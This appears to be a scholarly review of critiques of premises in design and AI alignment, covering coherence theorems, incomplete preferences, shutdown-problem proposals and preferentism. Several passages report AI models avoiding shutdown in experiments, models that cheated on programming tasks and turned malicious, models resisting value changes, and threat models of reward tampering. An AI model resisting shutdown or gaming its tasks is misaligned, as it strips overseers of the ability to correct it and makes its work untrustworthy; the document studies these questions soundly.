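They tried the approach on handheld guides for art museums. The guides worked reasonably well, so there was no impasse, but their designers treated a visit as a transfer of information from experts to novices. This left out much of the experience of being in a museum, including the presence of other people. The team first added a channel for visitors' comments, but visitors shared the designers' view of them as novices. They made limited use of the channel, and commonly explained that they did not feel they had anything of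 value to say.

The team then built on visitors' existing habit of choosing what to look at. Each visitor designed a small imprint, and the guide left it beside every object the visitor looked up. Other visitors could then ask who else had been there. One saw that only one person had visited an object before, and wondered if this might be "a kindred spirit". The failed comment channel was probably the more instructive design, since it showed that the assumption was not only in the technology.

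Designers once pictured a single user at a workstation. In a discussion of ethnography and system design, Anderson recounts how the spread of distributed computing turned their attention to work groups. Sengers and colleagues began another project when they noticed that there were research traditions of designing for individuals and for work groups, but none for couples. They built the Virtual Intimate Object, a small circle on a computer's taskbar. When one partner clicked it, the other's circle turned bright red and then faded over twelve hours.

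Five couples in long-distance relationships tried the device and kept logbooks, in which they could invent their own rating scales. One person added a scale for whether the device was "driving us apart" and rated it 4 out of 7. A 4 would be a neutral answer in an ordinary survey, but choosing to add this scale was itself a criticism. Raters who train language models usually can't invent their own scales, because the developer chooses the question.

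Sengers and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. It can suggest many alternative designs without showing which is better, and inverting a metaphor is seldom as simple as doing the opposite. They also want users to interpret a device in their own way, which makes it hard to say when a design has failed. Agre at least started from an impasse that a new idea should resolve. A designer who starts without one can invert almost any metaphor and get something interesting, but needs some other reason to think that the original assumption did harm.

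### Reflexive values for formal models

Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, bring this tradition to machine learning. Their main example is fairness. Computer scientists have written many mathematical definitions of it, and critics have replied with lists of "abstraction traps", ways in which a formal definition fails to reflect its social setting. To give modellers something more practical, Fish and Stark propose four "reflexive values" for judging a model.

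- Value fidelity is how well the model's mechanisms represent a value as people understand it in the setting where they will use the model. Suppose a modeller wants the equality defended by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which people have equal social standing. A statistic that compares how groups fare does not measure this.
- Accuracy covers the data, the stand-in measures and the meanings that modellers give to mathematical objects, as well as the model's predictions. A modeller who represents every relationship in a social network as one of a few simple links has made a claim about relationships, and it may be wrong.
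- Value legibility means that effects known to matter morally should be visible in the model, or that the modellers should deal with them in some other way. Some fairness techniques protect people in a great many combinations of social categories. Fish and Stark cite the objection that these techniques still cannot represent how society produces the categories.
- Value contestation is the recognition that people disagree about values and that modellers take a side. If they accept police records as a measure of crime, they also accept the decisions of the people who kept the records.

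Fish and Stark apply these values before, during and after the design of a model. Before starting, a team that includes the people the model will affect should ask whether to build it at all. It should also state its goals clearly enough to test them later. Otherwise, the designers can redefine fairness to fit whatever the system does. During design, they decide what to turn into variables. Fish and Stark warn them against assuming that a bigger model is better, because even interactions between two people are very hard to model. Afterwards, the designers check their assumptions against the system in use, including how people try to game it.

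The standard preference model does badly on legibility because disagreement among raters matters and the formula omits it. But the checklist can help only if the modeller already knows about the disagreement, and Fish and Stark do not show that people who use the checklist find more assumptions than people who do not. They say the method would benefit from pilot projects.

### Models of the body and its preferences

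In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) applied a method they call "decentering" to three health products. They looked for what each product's model treats as normal, then imagined a model that starts from the exceptions. They drew on agential realism, Karen Barad's view that a measuring apparatus helps to produce the phenomenon it measures.

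Zhu and colleagues examined two of the products as users. Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles, tells people whose cycles vary that they might want to turn off its predictions, and recommends hiding irregular cycles from the data. Yet they cite a study of 1.6 million cycles in which 22 per cent of people had irregular ones. They argue that adding more of these people to the training data would change the average cycle, but that the model would still predict a regular one. Alignment researchers who hope to correct a preference model by recruiting more varied raters may face the same problem.

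The second product was the Oura ring, which gives its wearer a daily "readiness" score. One of the researchers wore it for six months while having bouts of dizziness, nausea and other symptoms that lasted five to seven days. The score compares the last 14 days with a two-month trend, and it often missed or understated these short illnesses. She once went back to the app's normal mode because the score had improved, although she still did not feel well.

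The third product was a fitness app that the first author had helped to build. Some people exercise more when they see others who are more active than they are, and some when they see others who are less active. The app was meant to learn which group each user was in. It showed users a mixture of profiles and recorded which ones they chose to look at, how many steps they took and how motivated they said they felt. Once its estimate was certain enough, it showed them more profiles of the kind that seemed to suit them.

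Zhu and colleagues noticed that this design assumes "humans in the void", whose preferences do not depend on their surroundings. The app learned a user's preference in a mixed environment and then changed that environment. A user who likes to compare herself with less active people may feel differently once they are almost all she sees, so her preference would change as the app adapts to it. The researchers suggest modelling the environment as a second learning agent, so that the person and the environment can influence each other.

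This is the most valuable of their three findings because it identifies a possible fault in the procedure that an experiment could check. But they give no figures for how much users' preferences changed. They also acknowledge that machine learning already has a term, "concept drift", for data that change after a model has learned from them, so an engineer might have found the problem without reading Barad. The alternatives in all three cases are speculative, and the authors say their results do not generalise.

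### Explanations that people accept

Researchers in explainable AI try to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) used critical technical practice to ask where the "ability" in "explainability" lies. It may depend as much on the person who receives the explanation as on the model, though researchers mostly treat it as a property of the model.

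They had already built a system that explained the moves of a program playing the video game Frogger. They asked 60 people to play the game and explain each move, then trained a neural network on the more than 2,000 explanations. The network produced reasons a person might have given, without tracing how the program had chosen its moves. One version received only the small area around the frog that the program used, while another received the whole screen and could mention things the program had not used. Participants generally preferred detailed explanations, which the whole-screen version was designed to produce.

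Ehsan and Riedl then questioned the goal of making people accept an explanation. They describe an AI system that ranks patients' scans by priority for radiologists. If the system ranks an emergency too low, an explanation that encourages doctors to trust it will do harm, and one that provokes reasonable scepticism might help. They do not know how to evaluate explanations that provoke scepticism. Still, their question exposes a premise in their earlier studies, which measured how satisfied people were with the explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them in the program.

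### Lynch's objection and the threat of regress

The sociologist Michael Lynch made the main objection to this tradition. In *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000), he argued that researchers do not know more than others just because they examine their own position. The word "reflexivity" has many meanings, and an analysis of one's own assumptions can be as shallow or mistaken as any other, so its value depends on what it reveals. The objection applies equally to Pierre Bourdieu's "epistemological vigilance", a demand that researchers keep watch over their own concepts.

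Lynch seems to be right about this. Zhu and colleagues disclose that they are academics who live in places with good health services and are among the intended users of the products they studied. This helps a reader guess what they may have missed, but their analysis of Clue is more likely to be correct because of the 22 per cent figure, not because of the disclosure.

Suchman had accepted much the same point in 1985. She wrote that social scientists have no privileged position from which to analyse action, and that her only advantage was a record that did not depend on her analysis. Anyone who doubted her account could watch the tape. Fish and Stark also say that reflexivity is not enough by itself, so they added specific things to check. The best reply to Lynch is therefore to offer evidence that an unsympathetic colleague can inspect, without claiming any merit for the reflexive attitude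 itself.

Another worry is endless regress. If every model has hidden assumptions, so does every critique of a model, and every critique of that critique. Sengers and colleagues admit that their own principles create new centres and margins, and that reflection on everything by everyone can seem "all-encompassing and recursive". Zhu and colleagues add that even a commitment to openness excludes something. They call for constant work on these exclusions, which leaves open when to stop.

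Critics can still examine assumptions despite this regress, because they don't need a starting point free of assumptions. Nobody has one, and formalists work without one too. A researcher can hold most assumptions fixed while testing one, and can stop when a different answer would no longer change the design or the conclusion. The fitness app's assumption that preferences are stable is worth testing, because the designers would have to build the app differently if it were false.

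### Effects on products

Sengers and colleagues say that earlier critiques led to better technology. In one of their examples, the UTOPIA project, Scandinavian researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to develop a page-layout system for newspapers. In another, a group redesigned the Mozilla web browser so that people could see and manage the cookies that websites store on their computers. These projects came from participatory design, which gives users a say in the design process, and value-sensitive design, which studies the values of everyone a system affects. Sengers and colleagues point out that participatory design can fail to question values that designers and users share, so the clearest practical results come from methods that are less suited to finding the deepest assumptions.

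They also credit critiques such as Suchman's with helping to bring ethnography into technology design. This changed how some designers work, though its effect on any particular product is harder to trace. There is less evidence of what the newer methods have changed. Sengers and colleagues presented both of their case studies as works in progress, and neither Fish and Stark nor Zhu and colleagues report a commercial product that changed because of their critique.

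Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, reviewed 134 interactive systems published by researchers since 1996. Only 12 helped people reflect beyond describing their experience. Reflective Design's tradition came closest to Akhtar's ideal, while persuasive technology and human-AI interaction scored lowest. Akhtar chose the systems by hand and judged them by a standard they were not built to meet, so the scores do not measure anyone's influence. But they suggest that support for reflection is still rare even among research prototypes, especially those that involve AI.

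## Examining the premises of goals, utility and reward

Assumptions are quicker to check in decision theory than in design, where questioning the idea of the user requires building something and watching what people do with it. The main results of decision theory are theorems, so a reader can list the premises each one needs. To test a claim about how AI systems will behave, a critic can look up the theorem that supposedly supports it, remove one premise at a time, and work out what still follows.

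In alignment formalisms, a goal is usually a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes an argument that AI safety researchers had been discussing for about fifteen years. They believed that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have chosen. Advanced AI systems presumably won't make that mistake, so the researchers concluded that these systems will behave like utility maximisers. Many of them also inferred that such systems would gather power and resources and resist shutdown.

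### What the utility axioms prove

The best-known theorem they cited is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

- Completeness: the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
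- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

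An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

A small example shows what the axioms do. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing. If u(holiday) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, then u(book) is the chance of a holiday that the agent finds exactly as good as getting the book for certain, say 0.3. Completeness and continuity are needed to guarantee that such a chance exists. Independence lets the theorist replace the book in any larger lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a holiday. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of a holiday, and transitivity keeps the ranking consistent.

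This theorem does not address losing money or choosing badly, and it does not show that any particular agent satisfies the axioms. Thornley examined the other results that AI safety researchers had cited and found that none supports the claim either. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which overlooked completeness.

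In the comments on Thornley's essay, a critic offered their own small coherence theorem. It describes an agent by a function that takes any two possible worlds and returns the amount of money the agent would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, its preferences are not circular. The critic pointed out that completeness is built into the notation, since the function must return a number for every pair of worlds. The function therefore cannot represent an agent that is unable to compare two worlds.

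The critic thought Thornley was unfair, because an English summary of a theorem never lists every premise and other people had already doubted that an AI must have preferences of this kind. But the two soon agreed about what the theorems prove, which is more than Agre and his opponents settled about planning in several years. They disagreed only about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

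Completeness is a substantive assumption, though it may seem trivial because an agent that has to choose will choose something. Thornley tests for violations by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album probably still can't when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap. It violates completeness, but a single choice between the egg and the album would not reveal it.

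Philosophers have tried to show that rational agents cannot have such gaps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the utility axioms by describing agents who violate them and end up paying for something they could have kept for free. In his opening example, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he is back to his first contract and has lost $60.

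The money pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, needs only two swaps. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot compare B with either. It knows in advance which swaps it will be offered.

1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A-minus for B. The agent does not prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.
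3. The agent now has A-minus, although it could have kept A.

Unlike the professor, who wanted each of his swaps, this agent merely had no objection to its swaps, and Thornley's reply depends on that difference. He suggests that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would refuse A-minus. The policy does not require the agent to act against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

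Thornley proves that the policy always works if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. The policy could fail only by ruling out one option and leaving the agent with something even worse. Suppose the agent turned down A, the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, and the only other option, C, is worse than B. By transitivity, both options are then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned A down.

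Gustafsson thinks the agent has no good reason to follow this policy. When the second offer arrives, A is no longer available, so its loss is a sunk cost, and the agent should consider only the options it still has. In a forum reply, he accepts that the agent can remember A but says that this should not concern it, because neither of the remaining options is better than A-minus. He also designed a longer series of offers in which an agent that cannot count on its later self pays at the start to avoid a worse result, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

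Gustafsson's argument depends on the principle that the earlier parts of a decision should not affect what it is rational to do later. He acknowledges that the money pump for completeness fails if rationality requires agents to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. So the dispute is about a premise of the money pump, as Thornley claimed. For AI, Thornley's position seems stronger, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what advanced systems will do. An engineer could build Thornley's policy into a system whether or not the system's reasons for following it count as rational.

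John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different objection, that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose inferior strategies. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answered with a set of theorems about a rule for choosing plans. Under this rule, the agent chooses from the plans it now finds acceptable one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. Agents that follow the rule never foreseeably leave themselves worse off, even when uncertain about what will happen.

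Another worry is that such an agent will gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices, until it behaves like an ordinary utility maximiser. Petersen proves limits on this process when the agent meets options it had not considered. For choices the agent can foresee, he compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

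In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic, apparently Wentworth, replied that this distinction does not help with shutdown. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, people are left with that plan, even though the agent once found others acceptable. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so no complete ranking describes it. He agreed that preferential gaps alone would not make an agent safe, and that Thornley's proposal also needs its other conditions.

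Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences are a fault. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler says that when goods do not provide a single common benefit, people may be of several minds without being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Thornley's and Petersen's results in their critique of preferentism. They suggest that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task.

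### Using the gap to design agents that accept shutdown

In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, while one with the opposite preference will try to press the button itself. He therefore proposed using preferential gaps to design agents that have preferences only between possible futures of the same length.

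Thorstad (2026) examined Thornley's theorem in the same way in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. One of the theorem's six premises is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad asks what changes if a person first tells the agent to shut down. The agent then learns that someone thinks it may be about to do harm. If it cares at all about what people want, it will also see a difference between obeying the request and evading it. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A theorist who concludes that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions are leading to a catastrophe also has to assume that they care very little about human wishes.

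That assumption could turn out to be true, and Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their buttons. But the theorem does not supply it. Thorstad also examines what the proposed remedy costs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button that changed the length of the game. One of the two scores for these agents was Neutrality:

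Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps, and the sum covers all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that makes both equally likely scores 1, and an agent that always produces the same length scores 0. The other score, Usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

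In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both get the maximum Usefulness score, because each does as well as possible in the time it has. The more coins the designer puts where an agent can reach them only in the longer game, the further the neutral agent falls behind. Like "planning" in Agre's day, "usefulness" here has a formal meaning that differs from the everyday one, though Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

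*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up the continuity axiom as well. Its robot treats an instruction to shut down as infinitely more important than its task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. Gustafsson could find only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Someone who violates it may pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a better outcome, which looks foolish but is not a certain loss.

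### The boundary between agent and world

All these arguments keep the agent separate from the world it makes choices about. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute question that separation. They imagine Alexei, who is playing a video game. He is outside the game, so it cannot harm him, and he could in principle keep a full model of it in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside her world. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and other things in it can change her. The usual formalisms describe an agent like Alexei, although any real AI system is in Emmy's position.

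To maximise expected utility, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each available action. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns his actions into results, and try different actions in it, but Emmy is part of the function. Suppose she has to choose between five dollars and ten, and can prove from her own program that she will take the five. The statement "I take the ten" is then false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so she can also prove that if she takes the ten she will get nothing, which looks like a reason to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how Emmy could model a world bigger than herself, build a successor she can trust, and stop parts of herself from working against the whole.

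Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning contains the best reply. They treat the boundary between agent and environment as the limit of what the agent fully controls, which need not be the limit of its body or its knowledge, so a robot's own motors may count as part of its environment. They also let designers put the boundary in different places for different purposes. On this view the boundary is a modelling choice, and a critic should show that a particular choice leaves out something important. It probably doesn't for a chess program, but for a program that can edit the file containing its own reward, it leaves out the action that its designers should worry about most.

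Demski and Garrabrant said they were confused about the problems they raised, and they had no finished formalism to replace the old one. Their critique identifies a premise that is false of every physical machine, but it does not show how often that premise leads to a wrong prediction.

### Reward as a training signal

Alexander Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about inferring a system's goals from how developers train it. Many researchers expected a capable agent trained with rewards to seek reward for its own sake, perhaps by seizing control of whatever produces it. The textbook encourages this expectation by describing a learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", a line quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024).

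Turner's argument is about the mechanics of training. In the simplest version of a common method, the policy gradient, the computer changes the network's parameters θ after each attempt by

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward and α is a small constant. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The reward sets the size of the change. The network may never receive R as an input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent R. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. It might come to care about tidy rooms or about bins, or it might acquire a set of habits too loose to count as a goal. It has not earned anything by tampering with the reward counter, so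 training has not strengthened that behaviour.

Turner shows that training with rewards does not automatically make a system desire reward, but not that such a desire can't develop. Some programs, such as the game player AlphaZero, search ahead for the moves with the best predicted result, so something close to reward is part of how they decide. A system that understood how its developers were training it might also discover that aiming for reward works well in every task, and training would then strengthen that aim. His critics can therefore accept the formula and still expect some systems to seek reward, depending on the algorithm and what the system knows.

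Thorstad's analysis of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar shows why the distinction matters. Building on work by Turner and colleagues, they assume that a trained agent optimises some reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training, and that it is equally likely to have learned any such function. Suppose one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives a new function, under which shutdown is no longer best if the agent cares enough about the distant future. The new function fits the training just as well, because the agent met neither state in training. With more such states, the proportion of functions that favour shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

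Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. A person who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and language models also generalise to new cases. He is right that the assumption is implausible for language models, but he has not shown that they generalise towards accepting shutdown, and the experiments he reviews are mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind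 later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Most of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than a goal of survival.

### Three dogmas of reinforcement learning

Abel and colleagues look for assumptions in the field's habits as well as in its theorems. They call these assumptions "dogmas", though they say the word is harsher than they intend.

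Abel and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate on environments and neglect agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. It has no comparable model of an agent, only individual learning algorithms, each of which is one example of how an agent might work. Questions about embedded agency, or about where an agent ends and its environment begins, are therefore hard to express in the field's basic language. Abel and colleagues found this assumption by noticing what was missing from the familiar diagram of agent and environment as two boxes, much as Sengers and colleagues look for what a design leaves at the margin.

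Abel and colleagues also question the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would like more work on agents that keep adapting. There is a good mathematical reason for the habit, since every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy, and researchers can measure how close an agent gets to it. Without a solution to aim for, researchers need another measure of progress. Abel and colleagues ask what it should be but do not propose one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises them for recommending "adaptation" without drawing on evolutionary algorithms, which could help define the term. It suggests using ideas from open-ended evolution and theories of the origin of life.

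The last premise is the reward hypothesis, according to which all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Michael Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes and proved in 2023 that a suitable reward function exists if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which governs how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. Anyone who writes down a reward function for a goal has therefore accepted all five axioms for that goal, including completeness.

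Independence excludes some reasonable goals too. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If u(nothing) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. A designer who wanted a machine to share this preference for certainty could not express it as a reward on amounts of money.

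Defenders of reward can often fix a poor fit by adding whatever is missing to the description of the outcome, such as the disappointment of losing a near-certain million. But a designer who can always redescribe the outcomes can fit nearly any behaviour, and the hypothesis then predicts very little. Abel and colleagues ask only that researchers know what they give up when they write a reward function, and consider other ways to express goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. They don't propose to abandon reward, which they credit with many of the field's best results.

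### Theories that may make themselves true

In economics, a theory sometimes changes the facts it describes. Critics of these premises usually suppose that the facts about AI systems are independent of the theory. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines a possible example from economics, the Black–Scholes–Merton model. This is a 1973 formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. At first the formula fitted prices on the new Chicago options exchange badly. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the model, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive. The fit improved, until the crash of 1987 made it worse again. MacKenzie thinks the traders' use of the model helped make it true, but he acknowledges that the market may instead have grown more like the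 one the model assumed because trading became cheaper and easier.

Something similar could happen with utility functions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed pairs of them to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Each model had to say which outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order and fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

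P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so this formula is related to the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

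Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers are consistent. The evidence for completeness is much weaker, because the models had no option to mark two outcomes as incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's confidence in its answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a preferential gap could break ties consistently and appear just as confident. Thornley's test would distinguish such an agent from one with complete preferences, by slightly improving one outcome in an evenly balanced choice and checking whether the choice then tips towards it.

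Preference training may also have produced the structure. Developers commonly train chat models with a preference model that gives each answer a single score, which already assumes something like a utility function. If this training pushes a language model to act as though it ranked everything on one scale, researchers who then find a utility function may be finding what other researchers put there. Mazeika and colleagues reply in part that a reward model should not be confused with a language model's own values. They also found that the larger models' utilities resembled one another, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text before any preference training. Their explanation is plausible, because a scale for judging answers would not obviously produce a ranking of parrots and paintings. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would be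 a better test than comparing small models with large ones, which probably differ in training as well as size.

Even if the structure comes from the earlier stage, theory could still have played a part, because the training text at that stage includes writing about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed aligned or misaligned AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, cutting the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened both effects but did not remove them.

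Because the researchers controlled the training text, their experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect than MacKenzie could get from a market. But the models were small by current standards, and the documents described how AI systems behave, not the mathematics of utility. The results make it credible that stories about AI resisting shutdown encourage AI to resist shutdown, though they do not show that arguments for utility maximisation turn models into utility maximisers. Researchers could test that second claim by training one model on text about agents with complete preferences and another on text about agents with gaps in their preferences, then asking both about the egg and the album.

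In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic describes what developers are aligning but does not start from a utility function. On this account, a language model first learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Questions about the system's goals are therefore mostly questions about the Assistant's character, although Anthropic leaves open whether the network also has aims of its own.

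The account helps explain why models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became malicious in unrelated ways, as if training had taught them that the Assistant is the kind of character who cheats. When the developers instructed the models to cheat, cheating no longer implied a bad character, and much of the wider malice disappeared. Cheating earned reward in both cases, so the reward function alone cannot explain the difference.

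## Examining the model of users and their preferences

Any reward that a system learns from people depends on a model of those people. Critics can examine this model premise by premise, as with the utility theorems. They can start with the four theses into which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide preferentism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider these theses a cluster of views rather than a unified theory, and they say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

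### The four theses of preferentism

The first thesis holds that people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from this pattern, for instance by fearing a loss more than they value an equal gain. Some preferences also fit badly into a reward function that scores each moment separately. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier, so the designer would have to include the promise in the description of the present. People may also have no ranking for a function to represent when they choose between, for example, staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

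Their most fundamental objection is that a preference leaves out the person's reasons. Someone who knows only that a viewer preferred one film to another cannot tell whether she liked its humour or its length, and will predict her next choice poorly. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options under several concepts, such as beauty or health, weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then choose.

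The second thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that researchers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly. Thornley and Petersen's doubts about completeness apply here, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that for many utility functions, no computer could work out the consistent choices in a reasonable time. The theory also doesn't specify which preferences are worth having.

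Preferentists define alignment for a system that serves one person as satisfying that person's preferences. The objection is that preferences change and depend on context. A rater who says which of two answers follows an instruction better hasn't said what would be good for her overall, and a reward model trained on her judgments may be a poor guide outside the task. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that training on human feedback treats deep moral commitments and superficial likings the same way.

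Preferentists want a system that serves many people to satisfy those people's preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but that does not settle whether the model should do it, because the question left out the story writers' rights. Aggregation can also do harm when most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination. The critics doubt that any developer able to build a system that served all of humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so.

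### Roles, and the case for preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which means not assuming it knows exactly what a person wants, leaving hard choices to the person who faces them, putting someone's considered values ahead of a passing request, and refusing to harm others. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect them to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

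On this account, developers already do much of what the proposal requires. They ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and the raters' choices are evidence about those standards. If so, the proposal changes the description of preference training more than the procedure. It would still affect some decisions, such as whom to ask. A developer who wants to know what is harmful might give more weight to the people most exposed to harm, and one who takes authors' rights seriously might give copyright holders a veto.

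Other critics of preferences propose different replacements. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes that AI meet a minimum standard drawn from people's aspirations, such as being accurate rather than flattering. A preferentist could accept this standard, since what people want on reflection is still a preference.

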